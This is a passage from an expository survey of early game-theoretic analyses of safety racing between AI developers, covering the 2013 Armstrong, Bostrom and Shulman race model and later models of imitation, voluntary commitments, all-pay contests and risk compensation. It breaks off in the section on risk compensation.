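# Early analyses of racing between AI developers and of cooperation on safety

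## The problem and the people who first analysed it

Racing between AI developers may lead all of them to spend less on safety than each would like. A developer that wants a safe system has to test it, research how it behaves and sometimes delay its release. A rival that skips this work can reach the market sooner. If the rival then takes the customers, staff and investment, the careful developer has a reason to cut back on safety too. Between 2010 and 2022, a small group of academics and company researchers developed this argument and looked for ways to avoid the problem.

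OpenAI's blog post *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) illustrates the worry with an imaginary company that has built a very good image-recognition model. The company has not yet tested the model properly in real conditions and knows that it lacks the standards to test it fully. It releases the model anyway, because it fears that a competitor will get to the same niche first, and gambles that its limited in-house testing will be enough to prevent a major failure. A company could act this way even if it cared about safety. It might prefer that every company tested for longer, but believe that it would lose too much ground to competitors if it did so alone.

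### Five ideas from economics and game theory

The early writers took most of their vocabulary from economics and from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each cuts its price slightly to win the other's customers, so both keep the customers they had and earn less. This is a *collective action problem*, in which all the participants would gain if they all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) also use the example of a price war in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, and point out that it benefits customers. Competition law exists partly to stop companies from cooperating to keep prices up. Pollution has the same structure but harms the public, as does a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which each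 developer cuts safety effort because its rivals do. In this setting, a company *cooperates* if it keeps up an agreed level of safety effort and *defects* if it drops below that level to gain speed. Two companies can cooperate in this sense and still compete fiercely over everything else.

Askell and colleagues started from the philosopher Jon Elster's definition, which requires that each party do better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. Their own is a little looser and requires only that each party do better by not cooperating given what it *expects* the others to do. It therefore includes cases where a company would happily keep its standards if it believed that its rivals would keep theirs. Those cases matter because beliefs are often easier to change than payoffs.

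The *prisoner's dilemma* is the best-known case that meets Elster's stricter test. Police hold two suspects in separate rooms and offer each a deal for betraying the other. In one version, both get one year in prison if both stay silent and five years if both talk, while a suspect who talks alone goes free and the silent one gets ten. Each suspect does better by talking, whatever the other does: no prison instead of one year if the other stays silent, and five years instead of ten if the other talks. So both talk and serve five years, although they would have served only one if both had stayed silent. In his doctoral dissertation, *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage (2019) observes that people who picture AI competition this way will almost automatically be pessimistic about it, and suggests that another game may fit better.

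A *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Everyone driving on the left is one, because a single driver who switches to the right gains nothing and probably crashes. Everyone driving on the right would be another, and just as good. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, the only equilibrium is the bad one, in which both suspects talk, because either of them who alone switched to silence would go from five years to ten. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, applied the idea to teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. They imagined each team cutting its precautions slightly in response to the others, then slightly more, until no team could gain from a further cut. The resulting equilibrium may be very dangerous, even though no team intended it.

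An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Faulty brakes, for example, endanger pedestrians who never dealt with the car's manufacturer, as well as the buyer. Askell and colleagues cite a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. A company tends to spend too little on preventing such harms because it does not bear their full cost. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) applied the idea to catastrophes from advanced AI, such as a war between great powers or the loss of control over systems whose goals differ from ours. Those harms would fall mostly on people who had no part in building the technology, including people in other countries and people not yet born.

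The difference between externalities and collective action problems affects who can be expected to act. A factory owner who pollutes a river may be content with the arrangement, in which case the public has a grievance but the owner has no reason to fix anything. Polluters have a collective action problem, and so a motive of their own to look for a way out, only if they dislike the result themselves. Askell and colleagues believe that many AI companies are in that position and would prefer risks closer to what is best for society. Much of their hope for industry cooperation rests on this belief, for which they offer little direct evidence.

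The *first-mover advantage* is the benefit a company gets from arriving before its competitors. The maker of the first popular accounting program, for instance, soon has thousands of customers whose records are in its format, so a program released a year later has to be enough of an improvement to justify the trouble of switching. Askell and colleagues add that an early AI company might also secure scarce hardware, data or researchers. The larger this advantage, the more a company loses by testing for an extra month. Dafoe likewise argues that when the returns to moving first are large, both states and companies feel pressure to be less cautious than they should be.

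Nobody had established how large the advantage of going first is in practice. Latecomers can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes in the market and wait until regulations are clearer, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge work in economics which finds that these benefits often outweigh those of going first. They concede that their assumption may be false for AI, and that companies would then have less reason to race, so they describe their paper as an analysis of "more pessimistic scenarios", in which being first is worth at least a moderate amount. Their argument also covers contests with no final prize, in which several companies keep trying to stay ahead, because the same temptation exists for as long as nobody's lead is secure.

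### Chronology, 2010 to 2022

The companies and the analyses of their rivalry appeared over the same dozen years. In that period, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom also published *Superintelligence*, a bestselling book on the dangers of machines far more capable than people.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind in London |
| October 2013 | Armstrong and colleagues publish their model of a race between AI teams |
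| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| December 2015 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others announce OpenAI in San Francisco |
| August 2018 | Dafoe publishes a research agenda for AI governance, with a section on races |
| July 2019 | Askell and colleagues publish OpenAI's paper on cooperation |
| 2021 | Former OpenAI employees found Anthropic |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |

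Fortune (2025) reports that the founders of Anthropic had left OpenAI in late 2020 partly because they thought commercial products were crowding out safety research there. By then, two of the three companies existed at least partly because their founders did not trust how someone else would build the technology.

ChatGPT is a natural end point for the early period because, before it, no developer had a general-purpose AI product with a mass market. People writing about a race were therefore mostly reasoning about something they expected but could not yet measure. They also differed about who would be racing. The 2013 model has abstract "teams", which could be companies, laboratories or governments. Dafoe worried a good deal about countries, and about what would happen if armies came to see AI as a strategic asset. The OpenAI paper is about private companies and leaves governments that develop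 AI themselves for later research.

### An Oxford institute and the people who passed through it

The best-developed argument about cooperation between companies was published under OpenAI's name, but much of the thinking behind it began at Oxford. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute there in 2005, with three years of funding, to study very large questions about humanity's prospects. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, gives an insider's history, which he warns is neither complete nor unbiased. By his account, the institute spent its early years largely on the ethics of human enhancement. It turned to AI after 2009, when Bostrom started a book on threats to human survival and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*.

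The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had contact with industry almost from the industry's beginning. Hassabis, whose company was brand new, spoke at FHI's first conference on AI in January 2011, where an early manuscript of Bostrom's book circulated among attendees. Stuart Armstrong and Bostrom wrote the 2013 race model as members of FHI. Their co-author Carl Shulman contributed while a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, as MIRI noted when the paper came out. Brundage calls the paper the first formal analysis of an AI arms race that he knows of, and it heads the list of AI governance papers that FHI left on its website when it closed in April 2024.

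Allan Dafoe came from political science. He was an assistant professor at Yale with a secondary post at the Oxford institute, according to the speaker's note for *Governing the AI Revolution*, a talk at Stanford's CISAC. He then joined the institute in 2017 to set up a programme on AI governance. The programme grew into the institute's largest team and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI, in 2021. His agenda was a university document, but company researchers contributed to it. Among the people he thanks most warmly are Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and later a founder of Anthropic, and Jan Leike, then at DeepMind.

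Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield wrote the 2019 paper, and all three gave OpenAI as their affiliation. Brundage had worked at the Oxford institute while finishing his doctorate for Arizona State University. In his dissertation he thanks Bostrom and Dafoe, and describes the 2019 paper as a continuation of his earlier attempt to put the "AI arms race" into game-theoretic terms. Askell was a philosopher with a degree from Oxford and a doctorate from New York University on infinite ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes that contain infinite amounts of value. Hadfield, a legal scholar, was also a professor at the University of Toronto. Shulman, who co-wrote the 2013 paper, commented on their drafts.

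Some of the borrowing is visible in the arguments. In 2018 Dafoe conjectured that rivals would cooperate more readily if they trusted each other, if a betrayal would do the victim little harm and if it would gain the betrayer little. A year later, the OpenAI paper included those three conditions, with new names and a payoff table, among the five factors it relies on.

After 2019, Askell left for Anthropic. According to Lawfare's podcast, she leads the team that works on the personality of the company's Claude models and is the primary author of their "constitution", a document of more than 20,000 words on the values they should have. Jack Clark, who wrote the OpenAI blog post with her and Brundage, became one of Anthropic's founders. Brundage stayed at OpenAI until October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. In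 January 2026, he launched a nonprofit called AVERI to press for outside audits of the most advanced models (Fortune, 2026). This partly continues his earlier work, since opening up AI development to oversight was one of the four strategies he and his co-authors recommended in 2019.

The field's small size is a weakness because its analyses draw on one another. Dafoe cites the 2013 model when he says that racing makes catastrophe more likely, and Askell and colleagues cite it when they describe the race to the bottom, so their agreement should not count as three independent findings. All three start from much the same assumptions about speed and safety, and if those are wrong, all three are affected. People inside the companies shared the worry. Duettmann, Karp and colleagues quote Hassabis on the need to avoid a "race to the finish where corner-cutting starts happening and safety gets cut"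 in *Artificial General Intelligence*, their report on a June 2019 meeting in San Francisco that brought together staff from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google Brain and the Oxford institute.

### Two questions

The Oxford model shows that competition can erode safety under stated assumptions, but not that it does so in fact. Brundage thought that driverless cars were arguably already an example, with companies and local governments racing to lead the field and several people dead as a result, but he did not try to separate the effect of the race from the ordinary hazards of a new machine. Askell and colleagues left open whether an AI race would produce a collective action problem at all, and how bad the problem would be.

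If competition does lead AI developers to cut corners, the next question is what would let rivals restrain themselves together. Askell put the practical version, how to develop AI competitively without cutting corners, into the title of a talk at Harvard in April 2019, which the Berkman Klein Center's *Amanda Askell* page lists as "Having our cake and eating it too". A company can decide to be careful, but it cannot decide that its competitors will be, and it usually has to commit money and time before it finds out whether they were.

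## The 2013 model of a race between AI teams

Armstrong and colleagues modeled this predicament as a contest between several teams that each want to build the first AI. Each team decides once how careful to be, and a simple rule then determines who wins and how likely a disaster is. The original paper is an eight-page technical report, and the journal *AI & Society* published a version in 2016. The model is small enough that a reader can follow every step and see which assumptions each conclusion depends on.

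### The rules of the race

Each of n teams has a capability, c, which represents how fast it could build AI if it took no precautions. Each team's capability is drawn independently at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.

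Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and picks s = 0.6, for a score of 0.3. A weaker team, with a capability of 0.7, picks s = 0.2 and wins with a score of 0.5.

From then on, only the winner's safety level matters. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. In the example, the chance of disaster is 80%, but it would have been 40% if the stronger and more careful team had won.

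A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the teams' *enmity*. At e = 0, a team does not care who wins as long as the AI is safe. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity need not involve hatred. Bova, Müller and Harack apply the model to companies in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), and point out that a company may not mind losing much if the first-mover advantage is weak.

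A team gains more from taking risks when μ is low. Precautions can lower a team's score by at most 1. If μ is 0.1, the best possible team is only 0.1 ahead of the worst in ability, so almost any team can overtake any other by being slightly less careful. If μ is 10, the differences in ability are usually so large that cutting corners seldom changes the result.

### How careful each team chooses to be

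Each team looks for the safety level at which one more small cut would gain as much as it would lose. A cut improves the team's chance of winning but makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway. The best level depends on what the teams know about one another, and Armstrong and colleagues calculated it for three cases. In each, the formula applies only until it reaches s = 1, because s = 1 is total safety.

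In one case of the model, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The teams are therefore all in the same situation, so in equilibrium they choose the same safety level s, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n. Armstrong and colleagues thought this case was close to the real situation in 2013, because research groups knew their funding and staff but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

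Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. (The cut changes the result only if the team was about to lose by less than ε, and such near misses are rarer when capabilities are spread over a wider range.) Winning is worth s to the team, while losing to an equally careful rival is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is se. The cut therefore gains the team ε × se/μ. The cost is ε/n, because the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n and now has an extra ε chance of disaster when it does. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

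s = μ/(en).

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', it can base its precautions on that capability. The solution is then a rule, s(x), that gives the level of precaution for a team of capability x. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a stronger team always ends up with a higher score, since otherwise it would do better to discard some of its capability. The strongest team therefore wins, so a team of capability x wins if all n − 1 others fall below x, which happens with probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹.

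This probability determines what a cut costs. A weak team hardly ever wins, so it gives up very little by being reckless. The gain depends on how many rivals have scores just above the team's own. Stronger teams also take more precautions, so scores lie closer together than capabilities do, and a small cut overtakes more rivals than one might expect. Writing s′ for the rate at which safety rises with capability, the gain and the cost balance when se(n − 1)/(1 − s′) = x. A rule that makes safety proportional to capability satisfies this equation:

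s(x) = x/(en − e + 1).

With two teams and full enmity, a team of capability x chooses a safety level of x/2, so a team of capability 0.9 chooses 0.45 and a team of capability 0.2 chooses 0.1. The stronger of two teams has an average capability of two thirds of μ. At μ = 1, the winner's safety therefore averages one third, and the chance of disaster is 67%.

When everyone's capability is public, only the top two teams matter. Let Δ be the leader's margin in capability over the runner-up. The leader can afford precautions, but if it takes too many, the runner-up will find it worthwhile to cut its own and overtake. To win, the runner-up has to go below the leader's safety level by more than Δ. Its payoff would then be at most s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e)s. The leader is as careful as it can be without provoking a challenge when these are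 equal, which gives

s = Δ/e.

If the two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, as before, and e is 0.5, the margin is 0.2 and the leader chooses s = 0.4. To win, the runner-up would have to lower its safety level to just under 0.2, for a payoff of just under 0.2. It gets 0.2 by losing, so it does not lower its safety level that far. If the leader had chosen 0.6, the runner-up could have won with a safety level of almost 0.4, for a payoff better than the 0.3 it would get from losing. The leader has no reason to go below 0.4, because it is already winning and would only add to the risk.

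### What makes the race more dangerous

The overall chance of disaster is an average over all the capabilities that the teams might have. In the table, the race in each of the lower three rows differs from the race in the top row in one way.

| Race | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
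| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

Going from two teams to five makes this race more dangerous whatever the teams know about capabilities. A team that knows nothing about them expects to win only a fifth of the time, so it has less to lose from being careless. If capabilities are public, the runner-up is closer behind when there are more teams, and the leader's average margin falls from a third of μ to a sixth.

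Doubling μ has the opposite effect because ability counts for more, so a team wins fewer races by making the same cut in safety. Two teams that know nothing about their capabilities then take full precautions. As μ approaches zero, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

Lower enmity also reduces the risk, by an amount that depends on what the teams know. Halving it removes the danger altogether when the teams know nothing, and cuts it from 67% to 42% under public information. Under private information, where teams cannot see how strong the others are, the risk falls only from 67% to 56%, and the formula still gives a 33% chance of disaster when enmity is almost zero. The risk remains because the weakest teams hardly ever win and so take hardly any precautions. A slightly stronger team would rather win than leave AI to such a reckless team, but it has to reduce its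 own precautions to stay ahead. Each stronger team then has to do the same.

The effect of information attracted the most attention. In every row, the teams are safest when they know nothing. The formulas show that learning its own capability never makes a team more careful. At full enmity, a team that learns it has the highest possible capability chooses the same safety level that every team would have chosen in ignorance, and every weaker team chooses a lower one. At lower enmity, even the strongest team may choose a lower level than it would have in ignorance.

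Whether public or private information about capabilities is more dangerous depends on the race. At full enmity, the two are equally dangerous up to μ = 1, and public information is more dangerous beyond that. At half enmity and μ = 1, private information is more dangerous, with a risk of 56% against 42% under public information. With two teams at half enmity, public information remains safer until μ reaches about 1.67.

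Under private information, the winner is reckless only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. Under public information, the winner is reckless if the runner-up is close behind, however strong they both are. As μ grows, the chance that every team is weak falls much faster than the chance of a close finish, so private information is safer when μ is high. When μ and enmity are both low, public information has the advantage that a leader can see when it is far enough ahead to choose full safety. At e = 0.5, a margin of 0.5 is enough.

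This exception appears in the body of the paper but not in the abstract, which states without qualification that the danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. Someone who reads only the abstract will come away with a stronger warning against openness than the model supports.

### When more teams make the race safer

Under private information, adding teams can reduce the risk if μ is high enough. For example, when e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

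Adding teams has two opposing effects on safety. Each team is less careful at any given level of capability. A team needs a capability of 1.5 to choose total safety when there are two teams, and 3 when there are five. But a larger field is also more likely to include at least one strong team, which then wins and takes full precautions. The chance that all five teams fall below 3 is about 8%, slightly less than the 9% chance that both of two teams fall below 1.5. When all five do fall below 3, the most capable is usually close to it and so takes almost full precautions.

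This effect is small and appears only when the race is already fairly safe. At e = 0.5, a race among five teams becomes safer than a race between two when μ passes about 3.8, where the risk is about 5% in both cases. The effect gives little support to the idea that more competition would make a dangerous race safer.

### What Armstrong and colleagues recommended

Armstrong and colleagues thought people could do little to change μ, because the technology largely determines it. Their best suggestion was to steer research towards approaches in which a team gains very little by being careless.

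They were more hopeful about reducing enmity. Nations and groups could build trust, share discoveries, agree on common aims or merge into joint projects. Teams that coordinated this way might also agree to take more precautions than they would at equilibrium, though the model does not include such agreements.

They thought merging teams was the most helpful way to reduce the number of competitors. If five teams became two in the race with full enmity and μ = 1, the chance of disaster would fall from 83% to 67% with private or public information, and from 80% to 50% with no information. These figures are for merged teams that are no stronger than ordinary ones. A real merger would presumably pool talent and money, and might leave one team with a comfortable lead. Splitting teams up would help only when having more competitors makes the race safer, and the separated teams would have to forget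 how capable their former colleagues were.

Armstrong and colleagues advised teams to share what they know about capabilities when μ and enmity are both low, and otherwise to keep it to themselves. The model therefore bears on whether a developer should show off a new capability. The researchers doubted that anyone could control such knowledge very well, and they noted in a footnote that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. That is a serious difficulty for their recommendations, because reducing enmity and reaching agreements both depend on trust. The 2016 version adds that the practical lessons depend on the results holding up in more realistic models.

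### How much depends on the assumptions

The model combines a large prize for coming first with a rule that the highest score always wins. The size of the prize can be adjusted: if second place is still worth a good deal, e is low and the race is milder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, for instance, argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the benefits of winning may be smaller than supporters of racing believe.

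The model does not allow the certainty of the result to vary. A team that is even slightly ahead always wins, so when two teams are level, a tiny cut in safety can turn certain defeat into certain victory. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 blog post written partly with Nuño Sempere, calls this a "cliff" and argues that it drives a simple race to the bottom. The effect is weaker when teams don't know where their rivals stand, because they can't tell whether a small cut will make any difference. When this information is public, the leader and the runner-up end up in a position where a small change in safety can decide which of them wins.

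The post replaces the cliff with a chance of winning that rises gradually. A team should then cut safety only if the proportional loss in its chance of a good outcome, divided by the proportional gain in its chance of winning, is smaller than the share of value it would lose if its rival won. Suppose a cut makes a team's AI 10% less likely to be safe and the team 5% more likely to win, so the ratio is 2. If the team thinks a disaster is no better than its rival's success, it can lose at most the whole value of the future to that rival, which is a share of 1. The cut is therefore a mistake however much the team dislikes its rival.

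Of the model's conclusions, the warning against public information depends most on the assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses a more general version of the model to show that when luck plays a large enough part, public information is safer than private information, even between bitter rivals. In that version, it is still safer for teams to know nothing about capabilities, including their own.

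Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. They defend this partly by definition, since a careless team that builds a disastrous AI before the others finish has won. The defence works if the first AI settles the outcome, but not if teams run dangerous tests along the way or carry on after losing. The finding that more teams can be safer relies heavily on this assumption. When adding teams makes the race safer, the weak teams in a large field are still very reckless, and they do no harm only because they lose. If losing teams could also cause disasters, every extra team would add a source of danger.

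Every result in the paper depends on the assumption that safety slows a team down. Each unit of precaution takes one unit off a team's score, and without this penalty no team would have a reason to cut precautions. Brundage questioned this assumption in his comments for *Superintelligence 28*, part of an online reading guide to Bostrom's book. He wrote that customers may prefer careful companies, and that an AI that works closely with people over a long time may have to be safe to be any good. He thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality well, and useful mainly for testing assumptions and inspiring richer models. More recently, Rinehart (2026) argued in *AI has been a race to the bottom towards alignment* that the pressure to release new models has also given companies strong reasons to build better tools for checking how those models behave.

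These objections limit the model but do not refute it. A company will take precautions that improve its product even if its rivals do not cooperate. Other precautions, such as an extra three months of testing for a rare but catastrophic failure, may bring in no customers and delay the launch. The model then applies to those, and its percentages describe the risk that remains after companies have done all the safety work that pays for itself.

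The teams also choose only once. Armstrong and colleagues imagined a gradual slide into the equilibrium, but their model calculates only the equilibrium itself. No team can win back trust after a careless year, punish a rival for cutting corners or become more cautious as the danger becomes clearer. In a contest with many rounds, a team could keep up its precautions for as long as its rivals did. To do so, it would need to see what they were doing, which further weakens the case for ignorance.

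Repetition could also make matters worse. A reader commenting on *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* proposed a race of several hundred rounds, in which each round gives teams money and power in proportion to what they have invested in capability. A company with nothing profitable to show cannot pay for a research team of a hundred people. Teams would then feel pressure to hurry in order to fund next year's budget, even without a single great prize at the end.

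Armstrong and colleagues hoped the model might be useful in regulating AI, but it includes no regulator who can set rules for the teams. An enforced minimum of s = 0.8 would limit the chance of disaster to at most 20%, whatever the number of teams or their enmity. The very high risks in the table therefore apply to a race without effective law. The model cannot show whether a government could do the hard parts, which are measuring s and enforcing a minimum.

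The model also treats a disaster as equally bad for every team, whoever causes it. As Bova and colleagues observe, this would fit a catastrophe that destroys everything, or a lesser accident after which governments ban the technology. If a failure instead bankrupted one company and left its competitors unharmed, the assumption would not hold. A team would then have less to fear from losing to a careless rival, and so less reason to race against it.

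When enmity (e) is 1, a team regards its rival's success as no better than a disaster, which is a strange attitude if the disaster is human extinction. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents its own model, in which two states choose between racing and pausing, as an improvement on this point because it allows a disaster to be worse than victory is good. But the 2013 model can represent the same preferences with a smaller e. Suppose winning is worth 1 to a team, a rival's success 0 and a disaster −9. On the 2013 scale, which runs from 0 for a disaster to 1 for victory, the rival's success is worth 0.9, so e is only 0.1.

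With two teams and μ = 1, that level of enmity gives a disaster risk of zero if the teams know nothing, 10% under public information and 39% under private information. So fear of disaster makes a great difference in some conditions and surprisingly little in others. The upper limit on e does rule out teams that would rather see a disaster than a rival's success. Armstrong and colleagues mention such teams but leave them aside.

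The model does not give the real-world value of enmity, e, and developers' haste is not enough to establish it. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes whether people are racing from whether racing serves their interests. She imagines cities racing to haul huge wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, though nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The cities may be wrong to race. In the 2013 model's terms, teams with low enmity might cut precautions because they wrongly believe that the stakes of losing are high. Correcting that belief would then do more good than merging the teams.

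## Later models and what they changed

In the 2013 model, teams compete at no cost, choose their precautions once and calculate the best choice exactly, and the team with the highest score always wins. Later researchers relaxed these assumptions, and several of the conclusions changed. Their results are still theorems and simulations, not observations of companies. In 2026, researchers had volunteers, and then language models, play a simplified race. This tested some of the reasoning, but it did not test how AI laboratories behave.

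### Developers who copy whoever is doing well

Companies often imitate successful rivals instead of calculating an equilibrium. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between developers that behave this way. A safe developer advances one step per round and pays a cost, c, for its precautions. An unsafe developer pays nothing and advances s steps, where s is more than 1. Each round, the two rivals share a market worth b in proportion to their speed. The first to complete W steps wins a prize, B, and they split it if they tie.

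A developer that cuts corners on safety can lose in two ways. If it cuts corners in every round, it has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, and if it does so in half the rounds, that probability is halved. Inspectors may also catch it in any round in which it is unsafe, and it then loses that round's income.

Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers who race in pairs. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy their rival's last move. From time to time, a developer compares its results with another's and may switch to the other's strategy, with a switch more likely when the difference in results is bigger.

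This example uses their values of b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, B = 10,000 and W = 100, and assumes no inspectors and a setback risk of 60%. The average payoffs per round are as follows.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer gets | 51 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe developer gets | 61 | 31 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two unsafe developers get 31 each but would have got 51 each if both had been safe. Unsafe development spreads through the population until almost everyone practises it.

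The outcome depends on p, the risk of a setback. When the prize is much larger than the income from each round, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if p is above 1 − 1/s, but safe development spreads by imitation only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). The 3 appears because, in a population split evenly between the two types, a safe developer wins a third as much of the prize as an unsafe one. The safe developer wins half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, while the unsafe developer wins all of it against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one. At s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78.

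Han and colleagues call the region between those boundaries the dilemma zone. Unsafe development wins there, although safe development would be better for all the developers. In the upper part of the zone, above a risk of about 0.67, two safe developers would have no reason to switch to unsafe development. Imitation still favours the unsafe strategy, because a safe developer that meets an unsafe one loses almost everything.

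Developers become safe without regulation when the risk of a setback is above 78%. Regulation would do harm by the model's measure when the risk is below 33%. At a 20% risk, for example, two unsafe developers each receive a payoff of about 62 per round, and a rule that forced both to be safe would reduce each payoff by about 11.

That last result depends heavily on whose losses count. In the model, only the careless developer suffers the setback. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which its rivals share the setback, and found the same zones in a short race. Neither version includes harm to the public. A developer may reasonably accept a 20% chance of ruining its own company, but if the same failure would injure thousands of customers, the range of risks at which unsafe development is better for everyone would shrink or disappear.

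A very long race can reverse the dilemma. With W at a million steps, the prize hardly matters compared with the income from each round. Suppose inspectors catch unsafe work half the time and the setback risk is 10%. Two unsafe developers average 1.35 per round and two safe ones average 1. When a safe developer faces an unsafe one, the safe developer averages 1.8, because it gets the whole market whenever inspectors catch its rival, and the rival averages 1.08. Safe development therefore spreads, although the developers would earn more if all of them took risks. Han and colleagues conclude that governments should encourage risk-taking in such a case. This is again sound only if outsiders bear none of the risk.

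Adding developers widens the dilemma zone, because a single unsafe developer can win the race and a larger group is more likely to include one. The model therefore does not support the 2013 exception in which a larger field could be safer.

### Promises that carry a penalty

To intervene only in the dilemma zone, a regulator would have to know the risk in advance, and nobody knows this for a new technology. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) looked for a rule that would work without this knowledge. In their model, two developers can promise each other, before the race begins, that they will act safely. The promise binds only if both make it, and only a developer that breaks it can be punished.

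Punishment slows the offender down. In one case, it cuts the offender's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punishing developer's speed by 0.3. If developers punish all unsafe behaviour in this case, safe development becomes common even at many low levels of risk where developers would do better with unsafe development. When promises are voluntary and the risk is low, most developers accept the risk and make no promise. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, the most successful strategy is to promise, keep the promise and punish partners who break theirs. At higher levels of risk, developers mostly act safely without promising anything.

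Refusing to promise fails as a strategy in the dilemma zone, because developers who are willing to promise race unsafely against anyone who refuses. A refuser therefore never faces a careful rival it could exploit. The results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing.

Promises work less well when punishing a breach greatly slows the punisher. If punishment takes 1 off the speed of both sides, a safe developer has to stop completely to punish a cheat. Some developers then make promises they do not intend to keep. Han and colleagues suggest damaging a cheat's public reputation instead, which would burden the punisher less. They also assume that partners notice every breach, which is a strong assumption for private testing inside a company.

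### The cost of taking part

Developing advanced AI is expensive, so some teams may decide not to compete. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to a model by the economists Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri (2020), in which taxes and public procurement can reduce the danger of a race. The model is an *all-pay contest*, in which every competing team pays but only the winner gets the prize.

If a team invests x and its rival invests y, the team wins with probability ax/(b + x + y), where a is the highest chance of winning its technology allows and b measures how hard the problem is. (This b is unrelated to the market in the imitation model.) The prize is worth 1, and each unit of investment costs c. Each team tries to maximise its chance of winning without expecting to lose money, so it keeps investing until the two teams' total investment reaches a/c − b.

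Suppose a = 0.5 and b = 1 for both teams, but a unit of investment costs one team 0.1 and the other 0.125. The team with lower costs is willing to invest until the total reaches 4, and the other only until it reaches 3. The lower-cost team invests 4 and has a 40% chance of winning. Its rival stays out, because with 4 already invested, any investment it made would lose money. Naudé and Dimitri infer that a race for general AI, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, is unlikely to have many entrants.

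This conclusion depends on what the teams want. A team that cares only about winning can have the race to itself, but if the team with lower costs maximises its profit instead, it invests less and its rival invests too. In the same example, it then invests 0.8 and its rival 2.2.

A tax on the prize discourages investment. At a rate of 50%, the investment of the team with lower costs falls from 4 to 1.5, and its chance of success falls from 40% to 30%. At 80%, nobody invests. Naudé and Dimitri would set a higher rate for more dangerous AI, to give teams a reason to build safer AI.

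Naudé and Dimitri also suggest that governments buy less ambitious systems, which would act as a second prize, and attach safety conditions to the purchase. But a second prize raises investment. If the team with lower costs could also win a second prize worth 0.2 with the same technology, its investment would rise from 4 to 5. Its chance of building the dominant AI would then rise to about 42%, whether or not that AI was safe. Naudé and Dimitri accept that this makes public control more urgent. Their formula doesn't let teams choose a safety level, so any improvement in safety would have to come from the conditions attached to the money. The tax would require governments to measure how dangerous a system is, and they could collect it only after someone had built the system.

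### How a safer technology can lead to more disasters

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives two rival states the option to wait until they understand the technology better, which the teams in the models above do not have. Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3 and has some chance of rising a level in every period. A state may wait, or it may deploy any version of the technology up to its own level. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race. The most powerful version a state can build is also the most dangerous, because the state has had the least time to study it. A version one level down is safer, and a state that reaches level 3 can deploy without any danger. Enmity means the same as in the 2013 model.

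Suppose that safety research makes the most powerful version less dangerous. Each deployment is then less likely to end in disaster, but a state that would have waited or used a weaker version may now decide that the powerful one is worth the risk. This is called *risk compensation*, and drivers do it when they speed up after fitting better brakes.

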